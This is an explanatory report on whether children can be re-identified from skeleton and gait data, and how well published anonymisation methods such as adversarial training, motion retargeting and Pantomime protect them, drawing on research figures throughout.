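### Putting a real baby's movements on an artificial body

A laboratory can build a new picture instead of covering parts of the original. Hesse, Bodensteiner and colleagues (2018) did this in *Computer Vision for Medical Infant Motion Analysis* for MINI-RGBD, a public dataset of moving infants. With the parents' written consent, they recorded babies in a children's hospital using a camera that captures colour and depth, then fitted a three-dimensional model of an infant's body to each frame. The model, SMIL, describes body shape separately from pose, so software can keep a baby's movements and discard the baby's shape.

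The researchers averaged the shapes and skin textures of several infants to create bodies that belonged to no real child. They applied the recorded movements to these bodies and placed them on artificial backgrounds. The dataset has 12 sequences, each 1,000 frames (about 33 seconds) long, and includes the exact position of every joint. The artificial babies have neutral faces, no hair and hands that are always in fists.

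The original face, skin, clothing and room are gone, but the movements are real and can still reveal information about a child's health. *Cerebral Palsy Prediction with Frequency Attention Informed Graph Convolutional Networks* (2022) used labels from a medical expert who had watched the sequences and judged whether each infant's fidgety movements were normal or abnormal. Hesse, Bodensteiner and colleagues describe the dataset as preserving privacy, but they did not test whether someone with other film of the babies could identify them by matching their movements.

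Replacing a child with a computer-generated body may lose some clinical detail. In *Learning and Tracking the 3D Body Shape of Freely Moving Infants* (2018), Hesse, Pujades and colleagues asked two experts to rate the movements of 34 infants on a ten-point scale, both in the original film and in computer-generated versions. When the artificial body had the infant's own shape, one expert came within one point of their original rating in 91% of cases and the other in 79%. Both did so less often when the movements appeared on a differently shaped body, which protects privacy better. The experts did not rate the original film twice, so some of the difference may be ordinary inconsistency. They agreed with each other on the original film only 65% of the time.

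The method also needs depth data, which most existing recordings for the general movements assessment lack, and it is slow. Fitting the model took 10 to 30 seconds per frame in 2018. At that rate, a three-minute film at 30 frames per second would take 15 to 45 hours. Newer programs can replace a whole person in ordinary video. *ReGenHuman* (2026) describes one designed to leave no original pixel of the person in the finished film, but it preserves the scene, so a child's bedroom would still be recognisable.

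### When researchers need the face

Some research requires the child's face to be visible. Marschik and colleagues say that blurring would make film useless for studies that rely on facial data, such as research on social interaction. The ChildPlay researchers studied where children look, so they needed to see the children's eyes. Researchers studying whether a baby smiles back at her mother also need to see the baby's face.

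Replacing the face might help if the new one moved in the same way. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (2026) has this aim. Before relying on such a program, researchers should have experts code the same clips with the original faces and with the replacements, as Marschik and colleagues did with blurring. A smile that appears half a second late could change the result of a study of how quickly babies respond.

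The alternative is to leave the face unaltered and limit who can see it. *A transdisciplinary process-oriented approach to evaluate infant exposure to indoor dust* describes how researchers filmed infants with their caregivers and asked the caregivers for permission to share the videos with authorised researchers. Nearly all the caregivers agreed, but at the Indiana site only 24% also allowed the researchers to show short excerpts in public.

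## Can a child be recognised from a skeleton or a walk?

Software can recognise many adults from the movement of their joints alone. It can probably recognise many children too, at least when the recordings being compared were made close together in time, but researchers have tested this far less. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether software can still match a child to an old recording of her joint movements after she has grown.

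People can also recognise someone from movement, though not very reliably. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1977 experiment in which people tried to recognise their friends from eight moving points on the body. They picked the right person out of six 38% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

### How does software match a skeleton to a name?

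Matching requires two sets of recordings. Rao and Miao (2024), in *A Survey on 3D Skeleton Based Person Re-Identification*, call them the gallery, which contains recordings of known people, and the probe set, which contains recordings of the people to identify. Someone who wanted to name the children in a published dataset could build a gallery by running pose-estimation software on a sports club's captioned videos.

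The software turns each skeleton sequence into a list of numbers called features. Some features describe the body, such as bone lengths. Others describe movement, such as speed, joint angles and the time between steps. In early programs, researchers chose these measurements by hand. Most recent programs use neural networks, which learn from many examples to produce similar numbers for recordings of the same person and different numbers for recordings of different people.

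An invented example with two features shows how the comparison works. An unnamed girl's thigh is 1.08 times as long as her shin, and she takes 0.42 seconds per step. The gallery contains three girls. To make the two features comparable, the software divides each difference by the typical spread among children, here 0.04 for the ratio and 0.03 seconds for the step:

distance = √[(difference in ratio / 0.04)² + (difference in step time / 0.03)²]

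| Girl in the gallery | Thigh-to-shin ratio | Seconds per step | Distance from the unnamed girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.07 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Beth | 1.15 | 0.41 | 1.78 |
| Clara | 1.08 | 0.50 | 2.67 |

The software ranks Anna first. Researchers usually report how often the right person comes first (rank-1 accuracy), and sometimes how often they are among the first five. A real system uses many more features but still returns a ranked list, so somebody always comes first, even if the unnamed girl is not in the gallery.

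### What does an accuracy figure measure?

In most published tests, the right person is always in the gallery of enrolled people, so the software only has to choose one of them. An attacker usually can't assume this. A stranger with a school's videos, for example, may not know whether any child in the dataset goes to that school. The software then needs a cut-off distance beyond which it reports no match. A stricter cut-off reduces false matches but misses more genuine ones.

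Recognising a child months later and in another place is harder than recognising her within a single recording session. If researchers train software on the first half of a session and test it on the second, the software can use details peculiar to that session, such as the child's shoes, her tiredness or a knee that the pose-estimation program keeps misplacing. Duncanson, Horst and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling individual variation in human walking gait across populations and walking conditions*, warn that gait researchers have developed and evaluated models on the same people or the same dataset, which may bias their findings.

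A recognition score is also more impressive when the system has more people to choose from. A random guess among 40 people is right 2.5% of the time, while a random guess about whether two recordings show the same person is right half the time. The public collections of skeletons from depth sensors that Rao and Miao list have only 11 to 164 people each.

### How well does it work on adults?

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition*, trained three neural networks to recognise 40 people from the positions of 25 joints, which Kinect sensors had recorded as the people performed 60 kinds of action. On average, the networks ranked the right person first in 80% of the test recordings and among the first five in 97%. The training and test recordings came from different cameras but showed the same 40 people, so the experiment tested whether the networks could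 pick out a person from a group they already knew. It did not test how they would handle anyone outside that group, or whether they could recognise someone on a later occasion.

Strangers were much harder. Carr, Lu and Xu (2023), in *Linkage Attack on Skeleton-based Motion Visualization*, trained a network on 40 people and tested it on 66 others. In each trial the network received two skeleton sequences and had to decide whether they showed the same person, which was true of half the pairs. It detected 81% of the genuine matches (its recall), and 68% of the pairs it called matches were genuine (its precision). The usual combined measure is the F1 score:

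F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.74

This result is modest, because a program that always answered "same person" would score 0.67. The same figures imply that the network judged about 72% of all pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and wrongly matched about 38% of the pairs of different people. The skeletons therefore contained information about identity, but the network could not have identified a stranger from a long list. Neither Moon and colleagues nor Carr and colleagues report a separate recognition result for children.

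Walking under controlled conditions is far more distinctive. *Uniqueness of gait kinematics in a cohort study* (Park, Lee and Koo, 2021) recorded 488 healthy people in South Korea, with an average age of about 37, as they walked barefoot along a ten-metre track. Ten cameras followed reflective markers on the body. The researchers described each walking cycle by the directions of 16 body segments at 101 moments, leaving out the segments' lengths. Their best program was 99.71% accurate at judging whether two cycles came from the same person, compared with 50% for guessing.

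The gait software had an equal error rate of 0.27%, which is the error rate at the cut-off where it is as likely to accept a wrong person as to reject the right one. Park and colleagues calculate that about one in 300 randomly chosen people would have a gait similar to a given walker's. Fingerprint systems had an equal error rate of 0.022% in competitions, about a twelfth as high. The walking test was also easier than most real searches, because it used markers, which are more precise than pose estimation from video, and because each person's four gait cycles came from only two walks along the track, apparently on the same visit.

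Newer programs need only an ordinary camera. In *MHRGait*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate 184 numbers per frame describing the posture of the body and hands, without the person's bone lengths or body shape. Their program ranked the right person first 97.2% of the time on normal walking in a version of CASIA-B, a standard dataset of 124 people, and 67.8% of the time on SUSTech1K, which has about 1,000 people and complications such as bags and umbrellas. Guessing would be right at most about 2% of the time on either. Programs that use the body's outline are still more accurate on CASIA-B, according to *Explicit Time-Frequency Dynamics for Skeleton-Based Gait Recognition* (2026), but programs that use skeletons have rapidly narrowed the gap.

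Someone with only a published file of 21 keypoints could not run MHRGait, because it needs the video to estimate details such as hand posture. But MHRGait and Park and colleagues' result together show that a walk can identify an adult even without limb lengths. Carr and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that their network relied more on body shape than on timing. Both kinds of information can identify people, and a skeleton file normally contains both.

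### What do 55,541 virtual-reality players show?

The largest test tracked only three points on the body: the head and both hands. Nair, Guo and colleagues studied 55,541 players of *Beat Saber*, a virtual-reality game in which players slice moving blocks in time to music. Software trained on five minutes of each player's movement picked the right player among all of them with 94.33% accuracy from 100 seconds of movement, and with 73.20% accuracy from ten seconds. Random guessing would be right about 0.002% of the time.

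The Federal Trade Commission cited this study in its children's privacy rule, but the game's records did not include age, so nobody can tell from them how many players were children.

The training and test recordings came from different sessions, but any break longer than ten minutes started a new session. Every player was enrolled, and all played the same game. The software also had the positions of the blocks, so it could compare how different people responded to the same situation. A laboratory that asks every child to climb the same stairs gives an attacker a similar advantage, although it records much less of each child.

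Nair and colleagues also point out that software can identify people in groups of up to about 500 by learning only fixed traits such as height, but needs differences in movement to distinguish tens of thousands. Most collections of children's movement have fewer than 500 participants, so a child's size alone could help a lot in identifying her if someone has a recent recording of her.

Making the data less precise hardly helped. Nair, Miller and colleagues, in *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification*, used recordings of 500 players who had each played at least 500 times. They trained software on 400 recordings per player and tested it on 50 later ones. When the software combined the evidence from a whole session, it still identified every player in each of these tests:

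- the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of two metres;
- they kept only one frame per second;
- they rounded every position to the nearest metre;
- they kept only one number per frame, describing how far the left hand was turned.

Accuracy was still above 90% with random errors of five metres, which is far larger than the movements themselves. Guessing would have been right 0.2% of the time.

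Averaging helps to explain how software can see through such errors. If each frame adds an independent random error to a fixed measurement, the typical error of the average over n frames is:

error of the average = error in one frame / √n

Suppose random noise changes the apparent length of a child's forearm by 10 cm in each frame. Thirty seconds of film at 30 frames per second contains 900 frames, so averaging them reduces the error to 10 / √900, or about 0.3 cm. Software can therefore still measure the forearm, even though it visibly changes length from frame to frame.

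The players supplied far more data than a child who walks down a corridor five times. Nair and colleagues also tested only one game and did not combine the alterations, for example by both adding noise and removing frames. Their result shows that a skeleton can be shaky or low-resolution without being anonymous, but it does not show that software would recognise every child from a few seconds of noisy data.

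The effect of a delay is less clear. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) lists earlier results of 98% accuracy after 30 seconds, 63% after at least three days and 42% after a week. The experiments used different tasks, so these figures cannot show how quickly accuracy falls. One research team examined delay directly and found no effect over several days.

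*A Review of Motion Data Privacy in Virtual Reality*, by Xu, Wang and Lu, describes a more direct comparison among 61 people doing a training exercise. The best program identified 90.83% of them within one session, but the programs' average accuracy fell by more than half across two sessions. In another experiment, with 24 people playing virtual sports, accuracy reached 90.91% after a week. A delay can make recognition much harder, but a week is not always enough to prevent it.

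### Searching 10,000 children, or a class of 25

Suppose someone has an unnamed skeleton of a girl and a gallery of 10,000 named children that includes her. The software wrongly accepts 1% of the children who are not the girl. This sounds accurate, but:

expected wrong matches = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Even if the software also accepts the girl herself, her name is one of about 101. The searcher then reads in the dataset's description that all the children came from one class, and obtains named videos of its 25 pupils:

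expected wrong matches = 24 × 0.01 = 0.24

If the errors are independent, there is a 79% chance (0.99²⁴) that the same software, given the same skeleton, wrongly accepts none of her 24 classmates. Hers would then be the only name left.

The error rates from the tests on pairs of recordings give very different results:

| False-match rate | Wrong matches among 10,000 children | Wrong matches in a class of 25 |
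|---|---|---|
| 0.27%, as for Park and colleagues' walkers | 27 | 0.06 |
| 1%, as in the example | 100 | 0.24 |
| 38%, as for Carr and colleagues' strangers | about 3,800 | 9 |

A rate of 38% is useless for searching a city, but it would still narrow a class of 25 to about ten children. A teacher or parent might then be able to pick out the right child by watching the skeleton move.

The false-match rate may be higher among classmates than the average across all ages. If a developer measured the 1% rate on children aged 3 to 17, many of the comparisons would have been easy ones between a small child and a teenager. Among 24 children of the same age, the rate might be 3%, which would give an average of 0.72 wrong matches instead of 0.24 and still leave a very short list of candidates.

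Other information can also shorten a long list of matches. If the dataset gives the girl's age and sex, and only 400 of the 10,000 children fit, a 1% false-match rate produces about four wrong matches instead of 100. Knowing the town where the laboratory recruited its participants could rule out most of those.

### What have researchers tested on children?

A large re-identification test that included children used movement sensors instead of video. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) analysed data from 4,966 children and 9,485 adults in a US health survey. The children were under 18 and averaged about 12 years old. A sensor on each participant's right hip had recorded how intensely they moved.

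Na and colleagues added up the activity in 20-minute blocks. They trained software on each person's Monday to Wednesday and asked it to find the same person from Thursday and Friday. They did this separately for two rounds of the survey, each with about 2,500 children:

| What the software used | Children identified, 2003–2004 | Children identified, 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity alone | 10.5% | 11.5% |
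| Six demographic facts alone | 61.6% | 59.4% |
| Both | 87.4% | 85.5% |

The six facts were age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. From activity alone, the software identified 10.5% of the children, far above the 0.04% or so expected from guessing, but it still failed to identify most of them.

These figures do not measure recognition from gait, because a hip sensor that adds up activity over 20 minutes cannot record how a child bends her knee. The software may instead have recognised her by her timetable, such as when she walks to school. Na and colleagues acknowledge that daily rhythms could explain some of their success. The two sets of data also came from the same week.

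The result is still useful to anyone planning to release skeletons. The software identified about 6% of adults from activity alone, but it had to choose among almost twice as many people as it did for children. Relative to chance, children and adults were about equally identifiable, so the test doesn't support the idea that children's movements are too changeable to be distinctive. With activity data and all six accompanying facts, the software identified 94.9% of the adults in the first round, but with activity data, age and sex alone, only 32.0%.

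Na and colleagues also tried a more realistic search, in which a fifth of the records appeared only in the training data and another fifth only in the test data. The software could return "no match", and it was right for 90.5% of the adults in the first round. The researchers expected accuracy to fall substantially if fewer people appeared in both sets. The overlap would usually be smaller if a stranger searched the internet for children from a small study.

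Some large gait collections include children as young as two, but readers cannot tell from a single score for all ages how well the software recognised the children. A collection that recorded each child on only one day also cannot be used to test whether the software still recognises a child who has grown. Researchers could settle this by filming the same children walking each year, extracting their skeletons and reporting how often each recording matched the earlier ones.

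### Does growth make a child harder to recognise?

Growth probably makes an old recording less useful for identifying a child. Suppose a girl is 115 cm tall when a laboratory films her and 121 cm tall a year later. If the height of children her age typically varies by about 5 cm from the average, she has grown by more than the typical difference between her and a classmate. Software that relied on her size would then tend to pick a shorter child. Her proportions change more slowly, and an attacker who knows the dates of the recordings can allow for average growth, so some identifying information would remain.

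Studies of other biometric traits support this expectation. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025) summarises long-term studies in which facial growth significantly weakened face recognition, fingerprints varied more as fingers grew, and voices varied more as the vocal tract developed. The comparison does not include gait.

A child's walk changes as she grows. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Classification of Stride Patterns Associated with Children Development*, analysed the time between strides in 50 children aged 3 to 14. Older children's strides were more regular, even after the researchers adjusted for leg length or body mass. A four-year-old's irregular strides should make two recordings of her less alike, even if they were made on the same day, and she will probably walk more regularly by ten. But Wu and colleagues compared three age groups and did not try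 to recognise individual children.

*Perceptual-motor styles*, a review of individual differences in movement, describes two studies in which researchers tested more than 100 adults walking and retested some of them months or years later. Software identified the walkers with more than 99% accuracy from the pressure under their feet or the force on the floor. If a mature gait can remain recognisable for years, a recording of a 17-year-old's walk may remain identifiable for much longer than one of a toddler's.

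Recognition is least certain for infants. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether software can recognise a baby from her kicking, either the next day or a year later. The fidgety movements that doctors look for at three months disappear as the baby develops, so a later recording would contain nothing directly comparable. Software could compare body proportions, but those change quickly too.

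Growth gives children only limited protection, because the attacker's recording does not have to be recent. If a nursery posted a captioned video of a girl in the same month that a laboratory filmed her, the two recordings show her at the same age. Someone can compare them ten years later, with better software than existed when the laboratory released the data.

### When is a child easier to identify?

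In a dataset from a small clinic, each record may match only a few children. If a clinic treats 30 children, three of them seven-year-old girls, and only one of those girls walks with a crutch on her left side, a nurse or a parent who has seen her in the waiting room could recognise her from the skeleton without any software.

A rare diagnosis reduces the number of children a recording could show, and the condition may also make the child's movement unusual. A girl whose right leg swings outward at every step could be easy to distinguish from thousands of typical walkers, but she might be harder to distinguish from other children with the same condition. Surgery or physiotherapy could also change her gait. The adult tests described above give no error rate for such cases, so a hospital should not apply an average rate from healthy adults to its patients.

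If a dataset gives siblings a shared family code, someone who identifies one child has also identified the other. Even without a code, two records from the same town with the same filming date and a plausible age gap may suggest a pair. Software might confuse siblings with similar builds, but mistaking a girl for her sister would still lead the searcher to the right family. The concern is reasonable, but researchers do not appear to have measured this risk with skeleton data.

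People who know the child can recognise them without a gallery. A classmate may remember that a boy fell on his third attempt at the long jump and identify him from that.

### What can a skeleton reveal without a name?

Software can infer things about a child without knowing who she is. Moon and colleagues trained networks to classify people's sex from their skeletons and tested them on people who were not in the training data. The networks were right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Half of the 100 people in the dataset were in their twenties and the rest were 64 to 88. The sexes differ less in build before puberty, so accuracy may well be lower for young children.

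The way a person moves can also give clues to their age. Nair, Guo and colleagues report that viewers in the Kinder-Gator experiment correctly distinguished children from adults 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is imprecise because the recordings showed only eight people. Aloba and colleagues note that children and adults differed most when they did jumping jacks or jumped as high as they could, so how much can be inferred from a skeleton depends partly on the task. Wu and colleagues used stride patterns to classify children into age groups.

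Software can infer much more than age and sex. In their review, Xu and colleagues describe a study of 1,006 *Beat Saber* players in which software inferred 40 personal attributes with an accuracy above 58%. That would be weak for a question with two equally common answers, but better for one with many. The review gives no separate figures for children.

Inferences about health are the most sensitive, and they are often the reason for collecting the data. Marschik and colleagues' networks can detect fidgety movements from infants' skeletons. A doctor can use such a result to decide which baby needs further tests. A company with the same kind of classifier could run it on baby-monitor footage and start showing the parents advertisements for therapy without knowing the baby's name.

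Wrong inferences can do harm too, especially when a condition is rare. Suppose a company screens the skeletons of 10,000 children for a disorder that 20 of them have. Its software detects 90% of the affected children and correctly clears 90% of the others:

children correctly flagged = 20 × 0.90 = 18  
children wrongly flagged = 9,980 × 0.10 = 998

About 98% of the 1,016 flagged children do not have the disorder. In a clinic, a doctor would examine each child before telling the family that anything was wrong. A nursery that used the same software to decide admissions might reject a child without ever matching her skeleton to a name.

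## Can movement data themselves be anonymised?

Researchers can alter skeleton sequences so that software recognises fewer of the people in them. So far, the methods that keep the movement most useful leave many people identifiable, and hiding people better has meant damaging the movement. None of the main studies reports separate results for children, so a laboratory would have to test any of these methods on its own recordings before relying on it.

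### Why small changes fail

The joints of a body move together, so someone can often work out the position of a missing joint from the others. Suppose a laboratory films a girl from the side and deletes her left knee from half the frames. The remaining frames show that her thigh is 30 cm long and her shin 28 cm. In the frames where the knee was deleted, it must therefore be 30 cm from the hip and 28 cm from the ankle. At most two points fit, and at one of them the knee would bend backwards. Even if the laboratory deletes the knee from every frame, someone can still estimate the length of the leg, because the hip and ankle are about 58 cm apart whenever the leg is straight.

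Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, measured how much identifying information remains after such deletions. They used recordings of 57 adults (average age 23) walking with reflective markers on their bodies, and retrained their recognition software after each alteration. The software still identified the walker in 97% of recordings with the legs removed, and in 100% with only the legs kept. It identified 91% from each walker's average pose, which contains no movement. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers kept only the changes between one pose and the next. Removing either body proportions or movement was therefore not enough to prevent identification.

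Adding random noise to movement data tends to destroy the useful information along with the identity. In a test by Moon and colleagues, a moderate amount of noise reduced identification from 81% to 17%, but also reduced recognition of the action from 95% to 27%. Publishing only speeds instead of joint positions may not help either. Nair and colleagues used software that worked entirely from speeds and accelerations, and it identified virtual-reality players despite errors of two metres in the data.

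### Training one network against another

Moon and colleagues let a neural network learn which changes to make. Their system has three parts:

- an anonymiser, f, which turns a skeleton sequence x into an altered sequence f(x);
- an action classifier, h, which names the action in the altered sequence;
- an identity classifier, g, which names the person.

The objective is:

min over f, max over g: average of [ CE(y, h(f(x))) − α · CE(z, g(f(x))) + β · ‖x − f(x)‖² ]

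Here y is the true action and z is the true identity. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a classifier assigns a lower probability to the right answer. The first term is small when the action remains recognisable. The second lowers the total when the identity classifier does badly. The third penalises large changes to the skeleton. The number α sets how much weight is given to hiding identity, and β sets how much is given to staying close to the original.

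Training alternates between the identity classifier and the anonymiser. The identity classifier first gets better at recognising people from the altered skeletons, and the anonymiser then adjusts its alterations to make recognition harder. The action classifier stays fixed throughout.

This objective has a weakness when there are only two possible answers. If a classifier always gets a person's sex wrong, an attacker can reverse its answers. Moon and colleagues therefore trained the anonymiser to make the identity classifier uncertain instead of wrong. They replaced the second term with −α · H(g(f(x))), where H is entropy, which is highest when the classifier gives every answer the same probability. This did not fully solve the problem. In one version the sex classifier was right 42% of the time after anonymisation, so reversing its answers would have made it right 58% of the time.

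The simplest anonymiser in one study adds a small learned correction to each frame of movement data. On recordings of 40 people, it reduced the accuracy of identifying the person from 81% to 4.2%, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy in recognising the action fell only from 95% to 92%.

### What happens when the attacker knows the method?

Those results came from recognition software trained on unaltered skeletons. An attacker who adapted to the alteration would do better. For example, if a laboratory lengthens the shins in every child's recording by 10% before publishing the data, software trained on ordinary skeletons may fail to match the children. But someone who knows about the change can lengthen the shins by the same amount in recordings they hold of named children, then compare the two sets as before.

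*A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) showed how badly the weaker test can mislead. The researchers altered the gait recordings of the same 57 adults in several ways, including by keeping only the legs. The earlier experiment had already shown that retrained software could identify everyone from the legs alone. Yet software trained on complete skeletons did no better than guessing on the legs-only recordings, which would suggest perfect anonymity.

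In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a rebuilt version of Moon and colleagues' anonymiser. Software trained on unaltered skeletons identified 44% of the altered recordings. This does not directly contradict Moon and colleagues' 4.2%, because the rebuilt version used different classifiers and slightly different settings. When the researchers retrained the software on the rebuilt anonymiser's output, it identified 69%, compared with 75% before any alteration, so retraining recovered most of the accuracy that the anonymiser had removed.

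A laboratory can run the same kind of test:

1. Record each child in at least two sessions, preferably on different days.
2. Anonymise all the recordings.
3. Train several recognition programs on the altered recordings from the first session, labelled by child.
4. Measure how often each program identifies the child in the altered recordings from the second.

The laboratory should test with several programs because a method that works against one may not work against another. Moon and colleagues also altered recordings to fool one particular recogniser. Its accuracy fell to zero, but a different recogniser still identified 36% of the recordings. Hanisch and colleagues found that, against some kinds of noise, software performed best when trained on a mixture of clear and altered recordings, so the laboratory should try mixtures too. They also recommend testing with small groups of people who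 are easy to tell apart. This suits children's datasets because a real attacker may already know that every child came from one class or clinic.

### Putting the movement on another body

Animators use motion retargeting to transfer an actor's movements to a character with a different body. Carr, Xu and Lu (2024), in *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization*, adapted it to hide identity. Their program, PMR, works as follows:

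1. A motion encoder turns the skeleton sequence into a list of numbers intended to describe only the action.
2. A privacy encoder turns the same sequence into another list, intended to describe only the person, including limb lengths and style of movement.
3. During training, one classifier looks for the action in both lists and another looks for the person's identity. The motion encoder learns to help the first and defeat the second, while the privacy encoder learns the opposite.
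4. A decoder learns to combine the two lists into a realistic skeleton sequence.
5. To anonymise a recording, the program combines its action list with the personal list of a dummy:

new skeleton = D(M(person), P(dummy))

where D is the decoder, M the motion encoder and P the privacy encoder. For the final stage of training, the researchers paired people who had performed the same two actions in front of the same camera. They could then compare the program's output with a real recording of the second person doing what the first had done.

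In a test on 40 people, identification fell from 85% to 6.5% when everyone received the same dummy, and to 12.0% when each recording received a random one. Ordinary retargeting, without the classifiers, left identification at 19% with a single dummy, which suggests that some of a person's style survives a change of body.

Carr and colleagues measured usefulness by the error in the joints' positions, and by that measure PMR did well. The 2026 tests, by some of the same researchers, were much less favourable. This time they retrained software on each method's output, both to identify the 40 people and to recognise 49 actions:

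| Method | People identified | Actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Moon and colleagues' anonymiser | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| MIRAGE | 43.4% | 83.9% |
| PMR | 24.2% | 19.9% |
| DisentangledTMR, a newer retargeting program | 12.2% | 55.4% |
| Guessing | 2.5% | about 2% |

PMR hid much of the information that identifies a person, but it also removed most of the information about what the person was doing. DisentangledTMR hid more of the identity and kept more of the action, but it still lost more than a third of the actions that software could recognise in the original data.

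Like Moon and colleagues' method, MIRAGE, Carr and colleagues' own method in the 2026 paper, adds a correction to each frame, but it also takes the earlier frames into account. It moved each joint by an average of 21 cm, yet the best attacker still identified 49% of the recordings. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE reduces the leakage of identity but "does not anonymize".

The dummy used for retargeting in these experiments was a real participant. If a laboratory used one child as the dummy for a whole dataset, it would publish an approximation of that child's proportions in every file. An averaged or invented body would be better.

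### Pantomime: adding noise to a description of the pose

*Pantomime*, by Hanisch, Todt and Strufe, also relies on noise, but adds it to a compact description of each pose rather than to the joint positions. Software can produce only plausible human poses from this description, so the altered pose should still be one a body could adopt. Moving the joints separately can stretch a forearm or bend a knee the wrong way.

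The program has four steps:

1. It fits a digital body model called SMPL to the recording. This separates the person's body shape from the angles of the joints, and from the body's position and direction in the room.
2. A model of plausible human movement turns the joint angles in each frame into a short list of numbers, z. The researchers tried two such models: VPoser, which describes single poses, and HuMoR, which describes the change from one pose to the next.
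3. The program adds random noise: a = z + γp, where p is a list of random numbers and γ sets the strength of the noise.
4. The model turns a back into joint angles, and the program applies them to a standard body. It discards the original shape, position and direction.

The program uses the same p for every frame of a recording. When the researchers drew new noise for each frame instead, the skeleton visibly shook and the recognition software identified more people. Real poses change little from one frame to the next, so software can treat most sudden changes as noise.

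Discarding the body shape would not have anonymised the 57 walkers. The joint angles estimated with VPoser identified all of them without body shape, and the direction of the body alone, as it turned slightly with each step, identified 94%.

Hanisch and colleagues tested Pantomime on three datasets, on which guessing would be right about 2% of the time:

| Dataset | People | Recordings | Movements | Identified before alteration |
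|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeTI-Locomotion | 50 | 4,672 | Four kinds of walking, and standing up from a chair | 83% |
| Horst-DB | 57 | 1,140 | Walking | 96% |
| HuMMan | 55 | 2,294 | 117 actions | 26% |

The paper's main result is that identification fell to 10%, which is five times the rate expected from guessing. The researchers chose that figure in advance and, for the first two datasets, increased the noise until identification was within two percentage points of it. Because 10% was a target, it matters more how much useful movement remains at that level.

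The researchers showed 224 adults short clips of moving points of light and asked how natural each movement looked and how closely it resembled the original. Adding noise directly to the joint positions produced movements that people rated close to "very unnatural". With VPoser, the ratings for CeTI-Locomotion were in the middle of the scale, and those for Horst-DB were better than "natural". HuMoR did worse, although they had expected it to do better.

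When software had to recognise the action in the CeTI-Locomotion recordings, however, adding the noise to the compact description worked no better than adding it to the fitted body's joint positions or angles. For action recognition, much of the benefit seems to have come from fitting the body model and discarding the person's shape. The movement model mainly made the result look more natural.

These tests are more convincing than Moon and colleagues' original ones because the attacker was adaptive. The researchers also tried a second recognition program and let it combine all of a person's test recordings. It identified people much more often in some of the versions set to 20%, in one case more than 50% of the time even before it combined recordings. At the 10% setting, the versions that added noise to VPoser's or HuMoR's own description still protected identities well.

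Combining recordings matters for children because laboratories often film each child many times. Suppose a dataset has 60 clips of each of 50 children, and software identifies 10% of the clips correctly. If its mistakes were spread evenly, the votes for a given child's clips would be:

votes for the right child = 60 × 0.10 = 6  
votes for each other child = 60 × 0.90 / 49 ≈ 1.1

The software would usually pick the right child by a wide margin. Pantomime resisted this better than the calculation suggests, presumably because the software kept choosing the same wrong people. A laboratory cannot assume that its own data will be as resistant. Releasing fewer clips of each child would reduce the risk.

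### The child whom an average hides

An average can look safe while one person remains easy to find. Suppose software identifies 39 of the 40 children in a clinic's dataset 1% of the time, and the other child, who walks with a crutch, 90% of the time:

average = (39 × 1% + 90%) / 40 ≈ 3.2%

For that child's parents, the 3.2% is almost meaningless.

Carr and colleagues found a similar imbalance in MIRAGE's output. They tested it with 12 non-adaptive recognition programs, which had been trained on unaltered skeletons. The programs' average accuracy was between 6.5% and 10.1%. For the typical person it was no higher than 2.2%, but one program identified one person's recordings 43.9% of the time. The same two people were the easiest to identify in seven of the 12 programs. The imbalance therefore seems to come partly from those people's bodies or movements, and adding another program to the test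 would not remove it.

A laboratory should therefore check the result for each child before releasing anything. It could alter the most exposed child's recordings more strongly or leave them out. Either choice makes the dataset less useful, because children who move unusually are often the ones whose recordings are most needed to train medical software.

### Do models of adult movement fit a child?

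Pantomime could distort a child's movement before it adds any noise. SMPL learned body shapes from scans of adults, and VPoser and HuMoR learned from a large archive of motion recordings, mainly of adults. While fitting the body, the program favours poses that are plausible under these models, so a toddler who walks with feet wide apart and arms held high could come out with an ordinary adult posture. A baby lying with both legs folded over the chest is even less like the training data.

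Hanisch and colleagues report that, even for adults, the fitting worked poorly on some recordings, including those of people standing up from a chair and sitting down. Fitting roughly an hour and a half of recordings took about a week and a half on one graphics card, whereas the anonymisation itself took 16 minutes.

Replacing the body model would solve part of the problem. SMIL, the infant body model used to create the artificial babies in MINI-RGBD, already describes infants' shapes. Pantomime would also need a model of how infants move, and training one requires a large collection of infants' movements. Somebody would have to collect a lot of children's data without this protection before such data could be anonymised well.

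Retargeting has a similar difficulty, because training PMR requires pairs of people who perform the same actions. Five-year-olds can usually jump over a rope when asked, but three-month-olds can't follow an instruction to kick. The dummy's size also matters. If the program puts a toddler's climbing movements on an adult's body, the feet no longer meet the stairs at the right height, which could mislead an expert judging how well the child climbed.

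Adversarial training does not need a body model, so a laboratory could train the anonymiser directly on children's movement data. But the anonymiser preserves only what its action classifier measures. In Kim and colleagues' dataset, a classifier that labels only the task would label both a steady child and a staggering one as standing on one foot. The anonymiser could then remove the stagger without penalty. To preserve it, the researchers would have to train the classifier on the experts' scores.

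### When the identifying trait is the clinical sign

Sometimes better training data cannot solve the problem, because the feature that identifies a child is also the one a doctor needs to see. If a girl's leg swings outward, for example, an anonymiser that removes the swing hides her symptom as well as her identity, but keeping the swing lets anyone who knows about it narrow down who she is.

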